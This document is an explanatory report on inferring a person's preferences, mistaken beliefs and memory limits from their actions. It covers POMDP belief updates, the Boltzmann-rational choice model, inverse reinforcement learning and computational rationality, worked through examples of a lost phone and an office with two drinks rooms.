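# Inferring a person's memory limits and mistaken beliefs from their actions, and what this means for learning their preferences

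## What the assistant sees and what it must work out

Preference inference is the problem of working out what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that took it up independently. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning. Both usually assume that people choose sensibly, given what they want, but people do not always appear to. For example, a woman takes a call in the bedroom, puts her phone down on the bed and does not touch it again. Ten minutes after the call, she looks for the phone in the kitchen and then in the study, though it cannot be in either room. A software assistant in the house has a record of all this and must decide what, if anything, to do about it.

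Her detour has at least three possible explanations. She may know about the bedroom but carelessly drift into the wrong rooms anyway. She may have forgotten the call, in which case the kitchen is a reasonable place to start because the phone usually turns up there. Or she may want something else from those rooms first, such as the dirty cups. A reminder about the call would help a great deal if she had forgotten it, do little if she were being careless, and only get in her way if she wanted something else. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, use a phone search like this one to argue that much behaviour that looks irrational comes from people acting sensibly when their memories are missing or false.

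### The parts of the model

To compare the readings, the assistant needs one description of how a person gets from seeing to acting that can hold all three. The usual choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for researchers in artificial intelligence, drawing on older work in operations research. It has these parts:

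- A state $s$ is the whole situation at one moment. Here it is the room the phone is in (and, strictly, the room she is in, which the sums below ignore).
- An action $a$ is something she can do, such as looking in the study.
- The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. The phone stays where it is, so this part is trivial here. It would matter if someone else in the house might pick the phone up.
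- An observation $o$ is what she gets to see, and the observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives its probability. Suppose a quick look into the right room reveals the phone 80% of the time; it might be under a cushion.
- The reward function $R(s,a)$ is a numerical statement of how good each outcome is for her, the formal stand-in for her preferences. Let finding the phone be worth 10 and each look cost 1.
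- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means she does not see the state, so she acts on a belief state $b$, the probabilities she currently assigns to the possible states. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given a belief state.

Kaelbling and colleagues split the decision-maker into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which picks the action. This split helps distinguish the three readings of the phone search. A faulty memory impairs the estimator, while carelessness impairs the policy. If the woman is collecting cups, both components work properly, but her reward function differs from the one the assistant assumed.

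### One belief update, with numbers

After an action and an observation, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum accounts for whatever the action may have changed. The factor in front of it weights each state by how probable her observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to one.

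Suppose she really has forgotten the call and, going by habit, gives a probability of 0.5 to the phone being in the kitchen, 0.3 to the study and 0.2 to the bedroom. She looks in the kitchen and doesn't see it.

| Room | Belief before | Chance of seeing no phone, if it is there | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Study | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
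| Bedroom | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives the last column. The kitchen keeps some probability because a quick look can miss things. The study is now the most likely room, so she goes there next. After she finds nothing there either, the bedroom becomes the most likely, at 0.56. Her search through the kitchen, study and bedroom is competent, and its only fault is the belief she started from.

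Searchers used the same arithmetic to look for the wreck of an airliner lost in the Atlantic. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) represents the possible positions of the wreck by 75,000 random draws. After four rounds of unsuccessful searching, it reweights each draw according to how likely those searches were to have detected a wreck at that spot.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a correctly computed belief state sums up the whole past, so no further detail about old actions and observations would improve her choices. But computing it correctly requires an intact record of those actions and observations. A perfect reasoner who had seen what she saw would put nearly all the probability on the bedroom. A belief state that differs from the perfect reasoner's, as hers does, is a biased belief.

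### What an action is worth under a belief

The value $Q(b,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\; V(b'_{a,o})$$

Here $b'_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after doing $a$ and seeing $o$, and $V$ is the value of the best action under that belief.

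Under her starting belief, a look in the kitchen is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$ on average if the phone is there and $-1$ if it is elsewhere, so the first term for the kitchen is $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 3$. The first term is 1.4 for the study and 0.6 for the bedroom. If she has one more look and there is no discounting, the second term for the kitchen is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, because there is a 60% chance that the kitchen look finds nothing, and the best next move is then the study, which by that point is worth 3. The total for starting with the kitchen is 4.8, slightly more than the 4.64 for the study and well above the 3.76 for the bedroom.

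The perfect reasoner's belief reverses the ranking. Counting a single look, the bedroom is worth 7 and the kitchen −1. The kitchen trip fits Zhu and colleagues' definition of a suboptimal action, one that is the best choice under the person's own belief but a worse one under the accurate belief. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that computing rewards from beliefs may seem strange, since the decision-maker appears to earn something merely for believing that things are going well. They answer that a correct estimator makes the believed probabilities the true ones, so the expected reward is the true expected reward. That guarantee doesn't hold for the forgetful woman, who expects a gain of 3 from the kitchen when the trip can only lose her 1.

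The second term of the formula counts what she learns as well as what she gets, and the POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. An observer may therefore see the same walk into the study whether she is checking if the phone is there or getting something she wants from the room.

### From a mind to its actions, and back

So far this report has dealt with the forward problem, which is to calculate what a person will do, or how probable each action is, from a reward function, a belief and a rule of choice. The assistant faces the inverse problem, because it has a record of the person's actions and must infer the preferences, beliefs and mental limits that produced them. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines both problems formally. Its forward map takes a setting and a list of parameters (preferences,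 beliefs about how the world works, mental limits) and yields a probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions, while its inverse map goes from such behaviour to the parameters.

Bayes' rule links the two, as in the model that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built to infer beliefs, preferences and noise together:

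$$P(\text{mind} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{mind})\; P(\text{mind})$$

The first factor on the right is the forward problem, so the assistant solves it for each candidate mind and checks which candidates made the observed actions probable. Suppose it starts with equal odds on the three readings, and the walk from kitchen to study has a probability of 0.1 for the careless woman, 0.6 for the forgetful one and 0.5 for the one collecting cups. The updated probabilities are 0.08, 0.50 and 0.42. Carelessness is now unlikely, but the other two readings are almost equally probable and will stay that way until she does something that one of them makes unlikely, such as walking past a dirty cup.

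People face the same ambiguity when they interpret each other's actions. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people the path of a character who ended up at the farther of two doughnut shops, and asked them to explain it. Participants suggested that he did not know about the closer shop, that he might like the farther one better, or that he had been heading for a vegetarian café and gave in to temptation on the way. The model's three highest-scoring explanations were the same three. One path is not enough to choose between them, so a method should not return a single confident answer here.

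Jarrett and colleagues state a stronger limit, that behaviour alone reveals nothing useful without assumptions about the person, because some combination of wishes and reasoning, however odd, will fit any record of behaviour. Every method therefore assumes what one part of the person's mind is like and infers the rest, and methods differ in which part they assume.

### What may be unknown

Five things could be missing from the assistant's picture.

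- The reward function. Does she want the phone or the cups? Inverse reinforcement learning looks for this and usually takes the workings of the environment as known, as *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) points out. A neighbouring method, inverse optimal control, does the reverse: it assumes the rewards and looks for the person's internal model of the world.
- The belief state. Where does she think the phone is? *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of how well machines can read goals and beliefs from behaviour, includes a method that infers a person's goal jointly with beliefs about where each object is.
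- The cognitive bound, a parameter for one person's mental limit. For memory it can be the chance, at each step, that she loses something she has seen. Her belief changes from minute to minute, while the bound stays put and helps to explain the changes.
- The noise in her choices, meaning how closely they follow the values $Q(b,a)$. The simplest user models put every mistake here. Some of the noise may exist only for the onlooker: Rawat and Rust explain that economists often treat each choice as fully deliberate, and put its apparent randomness down to things that the person can see and the analyst cannot.
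- The environment, both as it is and as she takes it to be. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, showed that actions which look poor can be close to optimal under a person's own mistaken idea of how actions work. If she thinks her phone-finder app shows a live position, when it shows where the phone last charged, she will follow it faithfully to the kitchen.

The last item can also change while the assistant watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning how to act well, so the usual assumption that the person's choices are near-optimal fails at the start.

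### Three kinds of observer

How many of the five an observer can determine depends heavily on the information it has, and papers that sound alike can differ a lot in what information they give it.

Some observers have only the actions, like an assistant that picks up nothing but footsteps. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse a case of this kind, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs (a "multi-armed bandit", after a row of slot machines). The observer sees the choices, but not the payoffs or the person's impression of them. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers a similar observer and concludes that, without further information, the actions can reveal only what the person believes about the rewards, not the rewards themselves. Similarly, footsteps towards the kitchen are evidence that she expects something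 there, but she may be mistaken.

An observer that also knows what the person saw is in a much better position. This includes the assistant with a record of the bedroom call and the observer in Zhu and colleagues, which receives the person's actions and observations and knows how the environment works. Such an observer still doesn't know what she currently remembers or the rate at which her memory fails, but it can calculate the belief that a perfect reasoner would hold and look for signs that hers is different. Both research groups describe their setups as passive observation, meaning that nobody asks the person anything or changes her situation. The shared term makes their findings look more opposed than they are, because only one group's observer has the person's observations.

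Finally, an observer may be able to intervene. The assistant can mention the call and see whether she turns round. If she heads straight for the bedroom, she had probably forgotten, and if she carries on stacking cups, she probably had not. Biechy and colleagues use a more forceful intervention, in which the observer makes an option yield no reward several times in a row, then checks whether the person gives it up. They penalize their observer for each forced failure, and Zhu and colleagues penalize their assistant for each hint.

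### Which unknowns matter for helping

If the assistant only had to predict which room comes next, it could often do so without separating the causes of the person's actions. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. To help, the assistant must tell the causes apart, and different causes bear on different decisions.

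Her reward function determines whether she needs help with the phone. It is also the most useful thing to remember for another day or task, since knowing what she believes about the phone today won't help tomorrow. Her belief determines what a reminder should contain. Her cognitive bound determines whether a reminder is worth giving, because someone who will forget it again before she reaches the stairs is better off with a direct instruction. This is why the assistant in Zhu and colleagues, which can stay silent, remind or suggest an action, estimates both her memory and her bound. No reminder can prevent a random slip, so noise matters mostly because it determines how much the assistant should infer from any single action.

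The assistant must know the environment before it can work out any of these. If it doesn't know where the phone is, it cannot tell a mistaken search from a sound one, so it cannot identify a biased belief to correct. Zhu and colleagues give their assistant this knowledge and also fix the person's goal in advance. Their assistant therefore cannot explain a detour by the dirty cups and must attribute it to memory or noise.

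## The assumption that people are optimal with random errors

An assistant that puts a detour down to noise needs some account of how noisy choices are distributed. Most researchers use the same one, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, as before, and the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the person's choices depend on value. A person who chooses this way is called noisily optimal, or Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules.

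Suppose the woman looking for her phone remembers the call in the bedroom and is only careless. A single look then has the same value for her as for the perfect reasoner, 7 in the bedroom and −1 in either of the other rooms.

| $\beta$ | Bedroom | Kitchen | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

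For her to visit the kitchen and then the study even one time in ten, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.02, a value at which she would pick rooms almost at random.

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves the log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(a')} = \beta\,[\,Q(a) - Q(a')\,]$$

This lets an observer who knows $\beta$ infer values from choices. The observer counts how often the person picks each of two actions, takes the logarithm of the ratio and divides by $\beta$. Rawat and Rust point out that this gives only the difference between the two values, since adding 5 to every value would not change the choices. Other options don't affect the ratio, so the odds of the person choosing the kitchen over the study are the same whether or not the house has an attic.

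### From psychology to language models

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) credits the formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose work on choice appeared in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden used it for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax.

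Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people demonstrate a task perfectly. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted a method that could handle real driving data, which is noisy and imperfect. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average features. Many distributions match these averages, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. This distribution is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes, with reward as a weighted sum of the features.

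They tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. On 7,403 other trips, the model's most probable route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. This modest gain shows that the formula predicts routes well, but not that it recovers what drivers want.

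When a person compares two things, the sum in the formula has only two terms:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\,r(A) - r(B)\,]}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward of each option. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, which was published in 1952. It is also a standard tool for training language models. People pick the better of two answers, developers fit a reward function to those choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this kind of training as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that many papers leave out $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1.

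### Why researchers keep using it

Assuming that people always choose perfectly would be worse. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the model requires each chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, so a single mistake permanently rules out the person's true reward function. With a moderate $\beta$, a mistake is only evidence against that reward function, which later good choices can outweigh.

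The formula is also easy to compute with. When each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map, the fitting problem in Ziebart and colleagues has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. Each step of the search adjusts the reward weights by the gap between the features of the observed routes and those the model predicts. Rawat and Rust note that assuming the randomness follows a bell curve, which is also natural, gives no exact formula for the choice probabilities and needs much more computation.

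The assumption that people are optimal with random errors covers far more than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any human behaviour towards a robot as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for something the robot might do. If someone hits the off switch when they could have left the robot running, the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it would have done next. Comparisons, physical corrections and spoken instructions fit the same pattern. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still apply the assumption to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

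The Boltzmann formula can also be derived from assumptions about the person. Jeon and colleagues derive it for someone who settles for a result that is good enough on average, assuming nothing else about how that person chooses. Ortega and Braun start instead from limited effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes their derivation as showing that the formula is the best policy for someone who begins indifferent between the actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. So at least one kind of mental limit leads to the Boltzmann formula, though the two-door example below shows that forgetting need not.

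Economists have a different defence, which rests on their view that the randomness reflects what the analyst cannot see. In their random-utility model, the full value of an action is $Q(a)$ plus a part $\varepsilon(a)$ known only to the person. The woman might go to the kitchen because she is thirsty. She always takes the action with the highest total, so she makes no mistakes. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution (the Gumbel, with scale $\sigma$), the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and

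$$P\big(Q(a)+\varepsilon(a) > Q(a')+\varepsilon(a')\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\,Q(a)-Q(a')\,]/\sigma}}$$

This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. A low $\beta$ now means that the analyst is missing a lot rather than that the person is careless, so an assistant that took this view would have no reason to correct her.

The two readings also differ slightly in $Q$. Rawat and Rust note that Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method, the first inverse reinforcement learning method to use the formula, scored each action as if the person would choose perfectly from then on. This treats the randomness as error the person does not foresee. In the economists' version, an action's value accounts for the hidden rewards still to come.

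The defence is good when the hidden influences come and go, but weaker when they persist, because the usual version assumes they are drawn afresh and independently at every step. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say researchers adopt it for ease of computation. The draws also have the same distribution for every action, so they cannot consistently favour one action.

### A better action is never less likely

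Suppose $a$ is better than $a'$, so that $Q(a) - Q(a')$ is positive. For any positive $\beta$, the right-hand side of the log-odds equation is then positive, so $P(a)$ is greater than $P(a')$. At $\beta = 0$ the two probabilities are equal. In a choice between two options, random errors can therefore make a person pick the worse one at most half the time, so the formula cannot describe someone who picks it most of the time.

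The proof applies to the options that the formula ranks, which may be single actions rather than whole sequences. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A driver who applied the formula at each junction would take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If one of the two that share a road became slightly quicker, the separate route would still be the most probable, although it would no longer be among the best. This mismatch comes from the layout of the roads, and applying the formula to whole routes removes it.

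To see how the limit affects inferred preferences, consider a man who prefers tea to coffee. His office has two drinks rooms, left and right. Each morning the staff decide which one gets the tea and post a notice in the lobby. The assistant sees him read the notice and open one of the doors, but it does not know which drink he prefers.

Suppose he forgets the notice on the way and guesses. He ends up with tea on half the mornings and coffee on the other half, so the log-odds are zero. The inferred difference in value is then also zero for any positive $\beta$, and the assistant concludes that he is indifferent.

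Now say he forgets the notice and always goes left, because the tea used to be there. If the tea is on the right on 70% of the mornings, he opens the wrong door 70% of the time. The assistant calculates

$$Q(\text{coffee}) - Q(\text{tea}) = \frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.85}{\beta}$$

and concludes that he prefers coffee. It would order him the wrong drink at every meeting.

Watching for longer makes this worse. If the assistant starts with even odds between a liking for coffee of that size and an equal liking for tea, the odds are about 30 to 1 for coffee after 10 mornings with 7 coffees, and about 500 trillion to 1 after 100 mornings with 70 coffees. The estimate of the supposed liking also converges on the wrong answer. With $\beta$ set at 1, its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3 after 100 mornings and from 0.80 to 0.89 after 10,000.

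The confidence grows so quickly because the formula treats every morning as a separate draw, when one habit accounts for all of them. Laidlaw and Dragan object to this assumption. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter, and a model that knows the goal still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence. They propose applying the formula to policies, so that a person draws a way of behaving once and keeps to it. The man's habit of going left would then count as one odd draw, and once the habit is clear, further mornings should add little evidence. The revised formula would still favour coffee somewhat, because always going left yields more coffee than tea and better policies remain more probable.

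### Letting β vary

Fitting a positive $\beta$ to each person changes the size of the inferred preference but not its sign. The man's supposed liking for coffee is 1.7 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.17 if $\beta$ is 5. Letting $\beta$ vary from day to day doesn't change the sign either, because each day's $\beta$ gives the better door a probability of at least one half, and so the average does too.

However, letting $\beta$ vary between situations can control how much each kind of evidence counts. Suppose the assistant also sees the man order from a menu, where there is no notice to forget, and he picks tea nine times in ten. If the two situations share one $\beta$, the evidence conflicts. If each has its own $\beta$ and the assistant has seen similar numbers of both, the best fit keeps his preference for tea and sets the $\beta$ for doors to zero, so his choices of door don't affect the inferred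 preference. The assistant then infers the right drink but not that he forgets the notice, so its designers would have no reason to think the data supported adding a reminder at the door.

Ghosal and colleagues fit $\beta$ for each type of feedback by calibration, that is, by telling people what to aim for and measuring how well they do. In simulations of small grid worlds, they used four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback on each. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value gave clearly better reward estimates than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true value. They also report that fitting $\beta$ helps when people's errors are systematic, which is evidence against dismissing the formula whenever people are biased. The door example suggests a possible reason. If the man were told to fetch tea and opened the wrong door 70% of the time, the best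 non-negative $\beta$ would be zero, and the assistant would learn to disregard the doors. (A negative $\beta$ would let it correctly treat his opening a door as evidence against his wanting what was behind it, as long as he kept choosing wrongly more often than not.) But calibration requires the observer to know the person's goal, and an observer who only watches isn't told it.

If the observer can't calibrate $\beta$, Ghosal and colleagues advise assuming a low value. When a person chooses perfectly, the true reward function is still among the best-fitting ones, however low the assumed $\beta$. When a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee to the man, the probability that he chooses the wrong door is 0.27 at a $\beta$ of 1, and less than 0.01 at a $\beta$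 of 5. A low guess therefore mainly makes the observer less confident, while a high one makes the observer overconfident and prone to interpreting mistakes as preferences.

### Which values go into the formula

The problem with the doors comes from the $Q$ values, not the exponential curve. "Better" in the proof means better according to whichever $Q$ goes into the formula, and the assistant used the values for a man who remembers the notice. But he thinks the tea is on the left. If the assistant calculates $Q$ from that belief, left is the better door for a tea drinker, and the same formula with the same positive $\beta$ makes him more likely to choose it, whether or not he gets tea that morning. His 70% error rate is then consistent with his liking tea.

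Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a substitution of this kind for people who are still learning. In one of their two user models, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta \hat{Q}_t(a)}$, where $\hat{Q}_t$ is the person's own estimate of the values at time $t$. They stress that the formula doesn't model learning, so they also have to assume that the estimate approaches the true values over time. That assumption doesn't suit the man in the office, who loses the notice again every morning.

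Economists usually assume that people's beliefs about probabilities match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption and cite a study of professional tennis that drops it. Anderson and colleagues could use players' choice of serves to infer what they believed about their chances, because the reward function is hardly in doubt when a server wants to win the game. They attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust also say that there has been relatively little work on inferring rewards from people of limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they cannot optimize or because their beliefs are wrong.

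## The assumption that people do the best their limits allow

Computational rationality is the hypothesis that people choose the best behaviour their cognitive limits allow. Like the random-error assumption, it holds that people pursue what they value, but under it we compare their behaviour only with what they could have done. For example, a man who has forgotten which drinks room has the tea can't follow the rule "go where the notice says", so we don't judge his behaviour by that rule.

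Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, give an exact definition. They describe a mind as a machine that can run some programs and not others. Each program amounts to a policy, in this case a rule leading from everything the person has seen and done so far to the next action. If $\Pi_\theta$ stands for the policies that a mind with cognitive bound $\theta$ can carry out, the person uses

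$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \mid \pi, E}\,[\,U(h)\,]$$

Here $h$ is a history, a whole sequence of observations and actions, and the utility $U(h)$ is how good that history is for the person. The inner average is over the histories that a policy could produce in one environment $E$, and the outer average is over the environments the person has adapted to.

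In the office with two drinks rooms, the tea is on the right on 70% of mornings. If the man always forgets the notice on the way, $\Pi_\theta$ contains only policies that ignore it. Always going right gets him tea 70% of the time, guessing 50% and always going left 30%, so a computationally rational man who has adapted to this office goes right every day. He will be wrong on mornings when the tea is on the left, but he is still computationally rational because no policy in $\Pi_\theta$ gets him tea more often.

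The man in the earlier example always went left because the tea used to be there. He fits the definition only if the outer average covers the office as it was before the tea moved. Lewis and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the environment in which someone is observed from the one that shaped their habits. They note that behaviour suited to the old environment can look poor in the new one.

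### Related programmes

Herbert Simon suggested in 1955 that some constraints on a person's choices are inside the body and should be treated like those outside it. On this view, a poor memory restricts a person's options much as a locked door does. Simon called the idea bounded rationality, but that term came to stand for rejecting optimality, so Lewis and colleagues chose a different name. They took their definition from bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian developed for artificial intelligence in 1995.

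Several groups of researchers assume that people do the best their limits allow, but they use the assumption differently. Lewis and colleagues use it to explain behaviour, by stating the limits, deriving the best policy and comparing it with what people do. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) put more weight on the trade-off between the effort, precision and timeliness of a computation, which makes how long to think part of the decision. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) note that infinitely many mental mechanisms could generate any given observation, so they combine optimality with realistic limits to narrow the search for the real one. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) had described a similar strategy as extending the notion of rationality from the problem a mind solves towards the steps it takes to solve it.

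An assistant would see the difference when the stakes change. If remembering the notice takes effort, the man may forget it on an ordinary morning but remember it when a guest is waiting for tea. If his memory has a fixed failure rate, he will forget equally often in both cases.

### Four causes of the same mistake

Suppose the man opens the coffee room on a morning when the notice correctly sends tea drinkers to the other room. The cause may be a limit, a biased belief, random noise or an unusual preference. Two small changes at the doors would help to tell these causes apart.

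| Cause | What happened | If the same notice also hung by the doors | If someone at the doors pointed to the tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | He forgot the notice on the way | Tea room | Tea room |
| Biased belief | He remembered it but had misunderstood which room it meant | Coffee room again | Tea room |
| Random noise | He knew where the tea was and slipped | Tea room, with slips as before | Tea room, with slips as before |
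| Unusual preference | He likes the view from the coffee room more than he likes tea | Coffee room again | Coffee room again |

The causes can overlap. Forgetting, for example, is a limit that affects actions by biasing beliefs. Other limits don't affect beliefs, as when someone knows all the relevant facts but has no time to work out which option is better. If the staff had posted the wrong notice, his belief would be false but not biased, because a perfect reasoner who read the notice would make the same mistake.

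An observer who cannot change a person's surroundings has to wait for them to change in the course of ordinary life. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, give the example of Janice, who takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf. She may prefer tea, or she may dislike climbing. The next day she uses a stool to reach the tea, but the coffee is higher still, so her preference remains unclear. On the third day both jars are within easy reach, and she takes the coffee.

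Zhang and colleagues also asked ten people to watch robots choose between charging stations at different distances and rate which station each robot preferred. Their model assumed that a robot makes the best trade-off it can between its preference and the effort of moving. The model's ratings were more cautious than the participants' but close to them ($R^2$ of 0.78), even though it was not fitted to their answers. This is evidence about how people interpret choices, but other experiments are needed to test whether people also make choices that way.

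### Why an irrelevant option can change a sensible choice

Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. People's choices systematically break this rule. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, analyse an experiment in which Wedell had people choose among three gambles. Two of them, an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, are worth almost the same on average ($9.96 and $10.05). The third was a decoy. In one version, the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, which offers a lower chance of a smaller prize than the first gamble but a higher chance of winning than the second. In another, it was a 62% chance of $13, which offers a lower chance of a smaller prize than the second gamble but a bigger prize than the first.

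The decoy made people more likely to choose whichever gamble was clearly better than it, and about 20% of choices reversed when the decoy changed. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and many had taken it as proof that people do not maximize value.

Howes and colleagues argue that the decoy is informative to someone who is unsure what the options are worth. Suppose options $A$, $B$ and $D$ have values drawn independently from the same distribution. With no other information, the probability that $B$ is better than $A$ is 1/2. Now the person notices that $B$ is better than $D$. Of the six equally likely orderings of the three values, only these remain:

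- $B > A > D$
- $B > D > A$
- $A > B > D$

$B$ is better than $A$ in two of the three remaining rankings, so the probability that $B$ is better rises to 2/3. Only $B$ has beaten another option, which is a reason to choose it over $A$.

A real chooser also has some idea of what each gamble is worth, so the full model gives the person two observations. One is a rough calculation of the value of each gamble $i$:

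$$M_i = p_i^{\alpha}\,U(v_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of winning, $v_i$ is the prize, $U(v_i)$ is what the prize is worth to the person, $\alpha$ lets them overweight or underweight the chance, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error in the calculation. The other observation is a set of comparisons showing which gamble in each pair has the better chance and which has the bigger prize. The person combines both observations with a sense of what gambles are usually like and picks the option with the highest expected value.

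Suppose the rough calculation favours $A$ by 3 to 2 and the comparisons favour $B$ by 2 to 1. If these two pieces of evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 4 to 3 for $B$. Without the decoy, the same person with the same preferences would choose $A$.

In simulations with randomly generated gambles, a chooser who used both observations did better than one who only calculated, provided the calculation was noisy. Without that noise there were no reversals. After adjusting three parameters, Howes and colleagues matched Wedell's results with an average error of 1.2 percentage points, and the model correctly showed no effect in a control condition whose decoy favoured neither gamble. In a harder test, they fitted the parameters only to how often people switched in the unexpected direction. The model still predicted reversals in the three conditions that had them and none in the control,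 but it overestimated the size of the reversals.

I think the word "maximize" in the paper's title is too strong. The 2/3 calculation assumes that the decoy turned up by chance. Wedell put it there on purpose, and someone who knew that would learn nothing from it about $A$ and $B$. The behaviour is optimal for naturally occurring options, and people carry it over into the laboratory. Wedell's two main gambles were also worth nearly the same, so participants lost almost nothing by reversing their preference. Howes and colleagues report that the effect weakens as the difference in expected value grows, a relationship that Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) examine in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*. This fits the theory, since even a rough calculation can identify the better gamble when the difference is large. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences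 in how individuals rank the options' attributes partly explain how their reversals vary.

Howes and colleagues conclude that reversals are evidence that people maximize value within their limits. But they point out that many imperfect ways of combining the two observations would also produce reversals and still beat using either one alone. So the reversals support only the weaker claim that people may be using the decoy sensibly.

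Even the weaker claim is a problem for preference inference. If people chose $B$ over $A$ half the time without the decoy and 60% of the time with it, an observer using the Boltzmann formula would conclude that the value of $B$ to them had risen by about $0.41/\beta$, but in the model of Howes and colleagues their preferences do not change.

### How the predictions differ from random error

The same contrast appears at the office doors. Suppose the man forgets the notice on half the mornings and goes right on those days, but follows the notice on the rest. A second, careless man always remembers the notice but chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Tea is worth 1 more than coffee to him, and $\beta$ is set at 1.73 so that he makes as many mistakes overall as the forgetful man.

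| | Wrong when tea is on the right | Wrong when tea is on the left | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful, does his best | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| Careless | 15% | 15% | 15% |

An assistant that only counted mistakes could not tell these men apart, but one that also noted where the tea was each morning could do so within a few weeks. If the staff began putting the tea mostly on the left, the forgetful man, once he had adapted, would make his mistakes on the mornings when it was on the right, while the careless man's mistakes would stay evenly spread.

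The forgetful man also has a reason to compensate. When he notices that he has forgotten, he can go right and expect tea with probability 0.7, or walk back to the lobby and be certain of getting it. Walking back is the better choice if he rates its inconvenience at less than 0.3, on a scale where he values tea 1 point more than coffee. The careless man already knows where the tea is, so walking back would only inconvenience him, and the formula always makes it less likely than going straight to the tea.

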